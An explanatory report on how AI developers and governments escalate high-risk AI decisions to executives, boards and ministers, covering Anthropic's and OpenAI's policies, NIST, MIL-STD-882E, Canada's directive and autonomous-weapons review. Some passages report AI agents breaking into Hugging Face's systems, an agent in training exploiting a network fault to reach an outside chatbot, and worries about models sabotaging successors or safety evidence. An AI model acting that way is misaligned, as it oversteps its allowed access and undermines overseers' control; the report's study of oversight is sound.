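# Escalating high-risk AI decisions to senior decision-makers: documents, explanations and review

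## What is escalated, to whom and with what documents

Escalation means passing a decision, with the evidence for it, to someone with more authority than the team that raised it. In AI, teams escalate decisions where a mistake could hurt people far outside the organisation, such as whether to release a model that can break into well-defended computer systems. The senior decision-maker who receives the decision is a chief executive, a board, an agency head or a minister, with the authority to approve, refuse or stop the proposed action.

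Much of the current practice comes from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They began publishing safety policies in September 2023. The evaluation group METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve companies with such policies by December 2025. Nine had stated conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six had done both.

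### The decisions

A go/no-go decision is a formal choice to proceed, change course or stop, and the earliest one in a model's life concerns its training. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

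Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, is easier to overlook because no customer sees it. Anthropic treats it as a serious risk in its own right. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the near-term concern about AI sabotage centres on models working inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, before its model Astra could be used more widely inside the company.

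Decisions about public release get the most attention, and in 2026 some developers held models back. OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

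Weakening a safeguard can matter as much as the original release, but a product team could easily treat it as routine. Filters that block dangerous requests also block some legitimate ones, so customers complain and someone proposes loosening the filters. OpenAI expected this problem with Astra and planned to keep adjusting the safeguards after launch to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Anthropic has committed to keeping its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust over time, but can change the specifics. Someone therefore has to judge whether a replacement is as strong as the safeguard it replaces.

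When AI is used in a sensitive public function, such as war, policing or welfare, the decision usually falls to an official whose organisation did not train the model. That official starts at a disadvantage because, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the people in charge of one part of an AI system's life often cannot fully see or control the other parts. Frontier developers' policies offer little help. Anthropic's policy, for example, mentions government deployment mainly as a setting where sabotage may later become a risk.

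### One model through the chain

Suppose a company is training a model called Heron to write software. The company and the model are invented, and real companies divide the work differently, but the steps are typical.

| Step | What happens | What it produces | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A test during training suggests that Heron can find unknown flaws in a web browser | A one-page notice that Heron may have reached a capability threshold | Head of the test team |
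| Tests | One team measures what Heron can do; another tries to break its safeguards | Results, methods and logs | Leads of both teams |
| Written report | Staff set out the findings and recommend release | A capability report and a safeguards report | The authors and the head of safety |
| Advisory review | Senior staff from outside the project ask for one more test, then recommend release to vetted customers only; one member would wait | A recommendation, with the dissent attached | Chair of the advisory group |
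| Go/no-go decision | The chief executive weighs full release, limited release and delay, and picks limited release | An approval with conditions | Chief executive |
| Decision record | Staff write up the decision while memories are fresh | The options, evidence, choice, reasons and dissent, and what would reopen the matter | Chief executive, with a copy to the board |
| Re-examination | Three months later an outside tester gets past one of the filters | A note that confirms, changes or withdraws the approval | Chief executive, on the advice of the head of safety |

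A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Heron's chain begins before anyone knows whether the model has crossed it, as Astra's did. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its policy. Because of that doubt, the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, the model would have spent more than three weeks under weaker protection.

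The chain needs two reports because it has to settle two questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two thresholds, applied in sequence. A model crosses the capability threshold if it could enable extreme harm when released without further protection. If it does, the developer then asks whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, is low enough for further training or deployment. Heron's capability report addresses the first question and its safeguards report addresses the second. A model can cross the capability threshold and still have acceptable residual risk, and OpenAI judged that Astra had Critical capability but safeguards good enough for release.

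Heron's advisory group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar division, with an advisory group below the company's leadership and a board committee above the leadership. The signature of Heron's chief executive is a risk acceptance, meaning a named person's recorded decision to proceed despite a stated residual risk. The advisory group and the chief executive are each a review layer, meaning a person or body that must examine the decision before it can proceed. Requiring the board's consent would add a third layer.

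### What the documents have to explain

Capabilities, impacts and design choices are easy to confuse, and a reader who mistakes one for another can approve something they do not understand.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. To check Astra against this threshold, OpenAI first ran ExploitBench, a benchmark on turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the score was hard to trust because the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did far better than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser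 and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. A capability report that gave only the 100% score would have left out the reason to doubt it and the better evidence from the later tests.

Impacts cover who could be harmed, how badly and how likely the harm is. NIST calls for organisations to document the likelihood and size of each impact they identify, good or bad, drawing on past uses, public incident reports and feedback from outside the team. Impacts are the weakest part of most documents on frontier models. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the historical failure rates of components, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that AI developers mostly have qualitative judgments, and that the numbers they do have often come from consulting experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic document on the overall risk of its models, uses phrases like "unlikely" and "somewhat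 unlikely" in its main claims.

Test results can leave out information needed to estimate harm. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. At those rates, about 85 of every 1,000 such requests would get past Astra's refusals, compared with 410 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but to estimate harm, someone also has to estimate how many attackers will try, how many of the 85 requests other safeguards will catch, and what the victims could lose.

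An executive who reads that a model "adds little risk" should also ask what baseline it was compared with. Some developers measure risk against a fixed point in the past. Others measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already impose. The Frontier Model Forum sees a problem with each approach. A fixed baseline can hold back a careful developer while careless ones continue, and a baseline that moves with other developers' models lets the total risk rise gradually.

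Design choices include what the developer built and what it considered and rejected. For Astra, OpenAI chose to limit advanced cybersecurity work initially to a small group of testers, apply stricter refusals to accounts it judged higher-risk, and add monitors that can stop the model mid-task. It published these choices but not the alternatives it rejected. NIST also has organisations consider viable alternatives that do not use AI. For Heron, the rejected options were full release and delay. Without knowing them, the chief executive's successor could not tell whether limited release was a cautious choice or a bold one.

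### Three readers, three documents

The engineer's report is meant to let another engineer find its mistakes, so it needs the details that NIST lists for measurement: test sets, metrics, tools, limits on how far the results generalise, and risks that nobody could measure. Heron's report would run to dozens of pages and include the failed runs.

An executive's briefing is meant to support a decision. Heron's is two pages long. It tells the chief executive that Heron can find browser flaws unaided and that the filters stop most, but not all, attempts to misuse this ability. It also covers the risk that would remain under each option and notes that one adviser favours waiting. Whoever wrote the briefing chose which technical details to keep and left out almost all of them. For comparison, the summary of findings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 takes up about four pages, while the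 analysis of the first threat alone runs to more than sixty.

A submission to a regulator is meant to show that the company has met its legal duties, so the law largely determines its contents. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers that have signed must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They also prepare a model report for regulators on each model's risks and safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for these purposes, and explained in 2026 that its separate *Preparedness Framework* also covers internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. An official who reads only the legal document will therefore probably get an incomplete account of OpenAI's practices.

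### Where the documents came from

The oldest of these forms is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in a paper posted in 2018 and published in 2019. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and sets out its intended uses, measured performance and limits. The system card came later and has a wider scope. Developers release it with a model to describe the tests they ran and the safeguards around the model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge that adoption of both is uneven, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

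Both kinds of card mainly serve people outside the company, and a system card may appear only after the decision. OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release and promised the system card for launch day. The safety policies introduced documents written to inform the decision. Anthropic's 2024 policy required staff to compile a capability report with recommendations on deployment and escalate it to the chief executive and a designated officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Developers have also begun to adopt the safety case from aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a report that makes a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate.

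NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, did much to link documents to executives. The framework is voluntary and is now being revised. Under its provision GOVERN 2.3, an organization's executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" in developing and deploying AI. According to a comparison chart by BSA, a software trade association, the first draft had executives consider decisions about development and deployment ultimately their own responsibility. BSA's own framework more specifically listed go/no-go decisions on high-risk systems among executives' tasks.

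NIST places an initial go/no-go decision early, once an organisation understands the context and likely impacts of a system. A later provision, MANAGE 1.1, calls for a determination of whether the system achieves its purposes and whether its development or deployment should proceed. MANAGE 1.4 adds that organisations should document the residual risks to buyers and users. But MANAGE 1.1 does not name anyone to make the determination. Executives must answer for it under GOVERN 2.3, which is different from making it themselves, and the Playbook that NIST publishes alongside the framework suggests delegating authority to each appropriate level of management. An organisation could follow all of this and still have to work out who decides, and on what evidence. There are five main views:

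1. Executives should decide on the basis of written reports from their own staff, since they know the organisation and answer for the result.
2. The approver's rank should rise with the level of risk, so that routine cases stay low in the organisation and grave ones reach the top.
3. Nobody should approve a system until its developers have produced a written argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe enough for its stated use.
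4. People outside management, such as independent directors, outside experts or regulators, should approve the decision or at least review it, because executives have an interest in going ahead.
5. Organisations should keep review layers few, because each one takes time and can blur who is responsible.

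## The case for letting executives decide on staff reports

Most frontier developers let executives decide based on reports from their own staff. Specialists test a model and write up their findings, colleagues criticise the write-up, and then one or two executives decide. The board usually hears of the decision and can step in, but does not make it.

The first argument for this arrangement is accountability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes every final decision, including the decision to accept residual risk. If the limited release of Heron, the invented model described earlier, went badly, it would be clear who had approved it. If a committee had approved it by five votes to four, no one person would be responsible, and each member could blame the others.

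Executives also tend to be closer to the evidence than a board is. Anthropic decided in October 2024 not to have its board approve the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical. The tests also don't settle much by themselves. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) conceded on its page of policy updates that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the evidence leaves that much room for judgment, people who have followed the model for months are reasonable candidates to exercise it.

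Whoever decides on a release must also weigh its benefits. A test team can establish that Heron finds flaws in browsers, but it is not well placed to judge whether to hold Heron back for two months when defenders could be using it to find and fix those flaws. A chief executive can see more of what is at stake and can also change the options. OpenAI's framework makes leadership responsible for resourcing safeguards as well as for the final decision, so an executive who refuses a release can then assign engineers to the missing safeguard.

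Executives can also act quickly. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership can order a step like the company's two-week training pause in the summer of 2026 without waiting for the board or even for its own advisers. In the fastest emergencies, though, an executive may also be too slow. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes an incident on 20 September in which an OpenAI agent in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Most of any future delay will therefore come from people deciding whether to give the instruction,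 which is a reason to settle beforehand who may give it.

### How Anthropic reaches a decision

Anthropic sets out its procedure in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The central document is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It covers all models publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. These include, at a minimum, any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

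In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report. They then ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and they usually ask trusted outsiders for feedback too. The drafters may use this feedback to improve the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy, receive the report along with the internal feedback and any outside feedback. This is valuable because an executive who saw only the report would not know which passages colleagues had disputed.

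The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and settle any resulting development or deployment plans. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside management, along with their decision and the internal feedback. The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only when marginal risk plays a major part in the argument for going ahead. Otherwise, they learn of the decision after the two executives have made it.

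Besides approving relevant development and deployment decisions, the officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, and receives reports that someone has broken it. Having one person do all this helps keep rulings consistent, but much then depends on who that person is. The policy also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

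### What a Risk Report must contain

The required contents fall into four groups:

- The facts: how Anthropic chooses which catastrophic threats to assess, what those threats are, what tests and other evidence show about each model's capabilities and behaviour, which safeguards are in place and how well they work, and any other material considerations.
- The analysis: the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations for the industry and meets the matching standards, an overall assessment of risk, a determination of whether the benefits justify the risks, and plans for further monitoring.
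- A review of the past: notable changes or lapses in safeguards since the last report, decisions to deploy models internally between reports, and any safety goals that the company changed or missed.
- An account of competitors, required when Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk: how its models and safeguards compare with those of others, how the comparison affected the assessment, what benefits come from continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

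The risk-benefit determination gives the executives their widest discretion. Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why, but the policy sets no method for comparing them. For example, it does not specify how much medical research would offset a given chance of a catastrophe. A reader can check whether the explanation exists and is coherent, but would find it much harder to show that Anthropic weighed the risks and benefits wrongly.

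The review of past decisions is unusual and may be more demanding. Suppose that in March, shortly after a Risk Report, Anthropic lets a new model run research inside the company. If the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must then discuss how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what has been learned since. A company that does this honestly will learn where its judgment tends to fail. The weakness is that the two people who approve the report may also have made the decision under review.

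### From model reports to Risk Reports

Anthropic used a different set of documents under version 2.2, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026. A capability report covered a particular model. If staff believed the model was still well short of the capability thresholds, they had to justify that belief in the report. A safeguards report set out whether the company's protections met the standard that a threshold required. The full assessment was due whenever "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements after training had accumulated. An earlier three-month timetable had led teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

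Staff could use these reports to tell executives about problems. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The internal capability report had disclosed this, so its readers could take into account that the scores might be too low.

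The executives' question was also narrower then. The company had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so they had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold and, if so, whether its safeguards were adequate. Version 3 replaced that commitment with a broader judgment about risks and benefits. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to achieve on its own from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies could set the pace of development.

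On balance, the executives now get more complete information and have more freedom in how they use it. A Risk Report covers models, threats and safeguards together, whereas the older reports each covered one model. But the company does not publish a Risk Report with each new release, and it has to provide an extra analysis of a newly released model only if that model is significantly more capable than those already analysed. When the gain in capability is smaller, the executives may be relying on a Risk Report that is several months old, plus whatever staff have written for the system card.

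### OpenAI's two reports and its advisory group

OpenAI adopted capability and safeguards reports in April 2025, in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, and noted the parallel with Anthropic's policy. The framework deals with "severe harm", by which OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Capabilities Report comes first. Before deployment, staff run automated tests on every covered model. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The report contains the results and anything that should affect how people interpret them. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders from different functions. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or recommend a closer study, which might involve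 expert attackers or laboratory work. The scores do not bind the group, since it also considers how sound the tests were.

If a model needs safeguards, staff compile a Safeguards Report. It should list the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm and match each one to the protections against it. It should also describe how well those protections work, assess the residual risk and state any notable limits of the information. Heron's report would list "a criminal uses the model to break into browsers" alongside the filters, the customer vetting and the results of attempts to get past both.

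With both reports in hand, the group has three possible findings:

1. It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and recommends deployment.
2. It wants further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
3. It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends different deployment conditions or better safeguards.

None of these is a plain recommendation against release. Even the third includes a way to proceed, and under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. This is sensible for a company that ships models often, because colleagues soon avoid advisers who only say no. But it may also make it harder for the group to tell leadership that no version of a release would be acceptable.

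Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation. It can also decide without the group's participation, because the group cannot "filibuster", OpenAI's term for holding up a decision. This is useful if leadership has to take a model offline urgently and some advisers cannot be reached. But the framework does not limit the power to emergencies or to decisions that make things safer, so leadership could also approve a release before the group had finished its work.

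If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for example because new evidence changes OpenAI's understanding of a model, the company can ask the group to process a report urgently while the group's chair works with leadership on any immediate response. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

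OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the group and the group's decision and reasoning. For major deployments, it also promises to publish its reasoning for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. The framework does not specifically require leadership to record why it rejected a recommendation, though a board member would probably want to read that explanation most.

### The rewrite of 2026

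In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted a broader approach that would build on the existing framework.

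OpenAI changed its practices before updating its written framework. It classified Astra as Critical under the *Preparedness Framework* on 1 September, and on 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. Version 2 therefore remains the most detailed public account of who decides at OpenAI, although some of the practices surrounding the decision have since changed.

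The clearest change is that OpenAI now runs classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. According to Constantin, this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost, and the company requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. An advisory group could have recommended this requirement but, without authority over the budget, could not have imposed it.

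On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

The first review comes before staff can use a model in their ordinary work. During research the model stays in an isolated environment, but once staff start using it, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore tests whether the model tries to get round safety or security restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to see how it tends to behave. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor, because a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning.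 The filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons must be configured the same way as those for the public.

Before public release, OpenAI runs a wider set of safety and alignment tests, and its most capable models also go to outside testers. Reviewers go back over the alerts that monitors raised while staff were using the model and check for changes in its underlying behaviour. Months of real use may reveal behaviour that a week of testing would miss, so this review probably gives executives some of the best evidence they will get.

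Adding a review before staff use fills part of a gap in version 2, whose reports are mostly about deployment. The model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Version 2 covered some internal agents and allowed for assessments during development if forecasts indicated severe risk, but those assessments depended on someone making the right forecast. The new scheme still leaves some uncertainty about who is involved. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, which implies that it doesn't have to, and the board's committee oversees them.

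### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

METR lists accountability (plans for internal and external oversight) as a common element of frontier safety policies, but companies assign the work differently. The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta published in February 2025 divided it as follows.

| Company | Who writes | Who advises | Who decides | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a response plan and a safety case | The company's safety councils, as part of their review | Governance bodies such as the AGI Safety Council | Government authorities, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety |
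| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend deployment | Outside experts, where appropriate | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The board, through its general oversight |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines, as needed | A leadership team | The public, through model cards and research papers |

Microsoft's document followed the argument for executives most closely. Staff had to make the case that safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium, that the marginal benefits outweighed the residual risk, and that the model could be released securely. The executive officers then decided. Google DeepMind gave the decision to councils, which brought in more points of view but lost some of the clarity of having one person answer for the result. The companies revise these documents, so some of the decision-making bodies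 may have changed since.

### Who chooses the advisers

The main objection to letting executives decide is that they also appoint their advisers and stand to gain from a release. At OpenAI, leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve for one year, leadership can reappoint them, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Members who want another term therefore have a reason to please leadership. Even without threats, leaders could prefer advisers whose judgment they find "practical", and after a few rounds of appointments the group would view risk much as they do.

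Leadership also controls the staff who write the reports. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, version 2 of the framework would not have prevented leadership from disbanding the team.

Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can require sacrifices from parts of the company and can conflict with immediate competitive and commercial priorities. A chief executive feels those priorities more than almost anyone. Their broad view of the company qualifies them to weigh benefits against risks, but it also gives them reasons to overrate the benefits.

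The companies mainly reply that other people can see what the executives have done. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026 all those staff received the full text, but the company decided that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously to recipients including at least one executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. They can take complaints about the officer to a board member. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI lets employees request summaries of test results and of the advisory group's recommendations. They can also propose that the company disclose a safety incident, but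 if people disagree, the advisory group decides.

Having 200 readers addresses the worry that executives will hide something, because a false statement about a test result would be hard to keep quiet. It does less to address the worry that they will judge badly. An engineer who thinks the chief executive has overrated the benefits of a release has no rule to point to, because the policy sets no standard for weighing benefits against risks. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

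The reply is also weaker because most of these people learn about a decision only after the executives have made it. That may be acceptable when a model runs on the company's own servers, since the company can withdraw it. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, a board that reverses the decision a week later cannot get them back.

Commercial interest does not always win, though. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models. Executives have a great deal to lose from a disaster attributed to them, which is the original argument for making one person accountable.

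The break-in at Hugging Face is more awkward for the defence because it casts doubt on the claim that insiders know their systems best. The new monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki publicly explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The people closest to the model had misjudged it before any report could reach an executive. But an outsider with the same test results might well have made the same mistake.

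## The case for tying the approver's rank to the level of risk

Frontier developers send most of their most serious decisions to the same one or two executives. Governments and armed forces more often decide in advance who may accept each level of risk. A project manager can accept a small risk, someone more senior must accept a larger one, and the largest may need ministers' consent.

Project teams have reasons to avoid senior review, which takes time, raises awkward questions and sometimes ends the project. If escalation is left to their judgment, they can keep a serious decision to themselves by saying nothing. A fixed rule tying the approver's rank to the risk level makes this harder because, to avoid escalation, someone would have to record and sign a risk level that is too low. The rule also makes breaches easier to find, because an auditor who sees that a junior employee approved a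 serious risk can identify the breach without having to work out whether the risk was worth taking.

The rule also saves senior people's time for the cases that need it. Suppose a welfare department runs 200 automated systems, and six of them could wrongly cut off someone's income. If the department head had to approve all 200, they would have only a few minutes for each. With only six to approve, they could read the test results and question the people who ran the tests.

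### The military safety matrix

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, covers hazards from hardware and software. The Defense Department issued it in May 2012, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence procurement, lists a September 2023 revision as the latest version.

A project team lists the hazards and gives each one a severity and a probability. A catastrophic accident could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million. People often describe the risk level as severity times probability, but the team doesn't multiply anything. It looks up the level in a matrix, which appears in a briefing from NDIA, a US defence industry association:

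| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose an army is buying a robotic arm that loads shells, and engineers find that it could crush an operator's hand. Losing a hand is a permanent partial disability, so the severity is rated Critical. The engineers expect the accident to happen sometime in the life of an arm, so the probability is rated Occasional. Together, these ratings make the risk level Serious.

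That level determines who may accept the risk. The Defense Acquisition University's *MIL-STD-882E, DoD Standard Practice for System Safety, 2012* explains that the officials are named in a separate Defense Department instruction, not in the standard itself. When the standard came out, the manager of a programme could accept low and medium risks. Serious risks went to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and high risks to the top procurement official of the army, navy or air force. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) works through scenarios for each level, with separate ones for joint programmes.

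The manager of the robotic arm programme therefore can't sign for this hazard. The executive must sign instead, and a representative of the arm's users must formally agree first, according to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. Both steps must happen before anyone works near the arm.

The engineers then add a guard that stops the arm when a hand comes close. If tests justify lowering the probability to remote, the risk level falls to Medium and the programme manager can accept the remaining risk. If accident reports later show that the guard often fails, the team has to raise the level again and go back to the executive. Senior approval is not meant to replace safeguards like this one. NDIA lists acceptance as the seventh of the standard's eight steps, after the team has reduced the risk and checked that the reduction worked.

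### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Before putting such a system into production, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the final results. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

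The assessment is an online questionnaire about the system's design, algorithm, data, type of decision and likely impact. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. Each answer carries a weight, and the total score puts the system at one of four levels. In the directive's 2024 text, the main requirements rose with the level as follows.

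| Level | Impact | Outside peer review | Who makes each decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | None | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| 2 | Moderate | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| 3 | High | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | The deputy head, who is the department's top civil servant |
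| 4 | Very high | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers |

Higher risk levels also require more documentation and training. From level 2, staff need written material on how the system works, and from level 3 they also need training courses. Departments must publish the peer review, or a plain-language summary of it, before they put the system into use.

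The government has kept revising the directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's problems. The Secretariat then proposed more edits in November 2024, in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Its later peer review guide (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025) still requires outside experts at levels 2, 3 and 4.

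Canada and the US military treat safeguards differently. In the US military example, the guard on the robotic arm lowered the risk level and therefore the rank of the approver. In Canada, carrying out the measures that the directive requires for a system's level does not lower that level, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A system that could wrongly cut off someone's income remains a serious risk however well staff supervise it.

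The difference would matter for Heron, the invented model that can find flaws in browsers. If the approver depended on residual risk, a team confident in its filters could send Heron to a fairly junior official, who would be the wrong person to approve it if the filters turned out to be weak. The Canadian approach is safer when nobody is sure how well the safeguards work. It takes more of senior officials' time, because even systems with excellent safeguards go to them for approval.

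### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) bases the choice of approver on the type of weapon and its intended use, not on a score. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs senior approval twice.

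Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports them. The officials have to verify seven points at each stage, and the main evidence changes between the two:

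| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Reliability | Plans for testing under realistic conditions | Assessments under those conditions, including possible enemy action |
| Failures | A design that makes them less likely and less harmful | Working protections, a monitoring regime and proof that staff can reprogram the system quickly |
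| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

Refusing a weapon is much cheaper at the first review, before the department has spent most of the money, but officials then have little more than designs and plans to judge. By the second review they have test results, but there is also a contractor and a budget in place, and a military service that wants the weapon. Holding both reviews is reasonable, though refusing a weapon at the second probably takes more courage.

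Systems exempt from the senior review include weapons that only attack targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and aircraft against incoming attacks by striking equipment rather than people. The directive also doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. If the military used Heron to break into an enemy's computers, the directive would not require anyone to review the decision.

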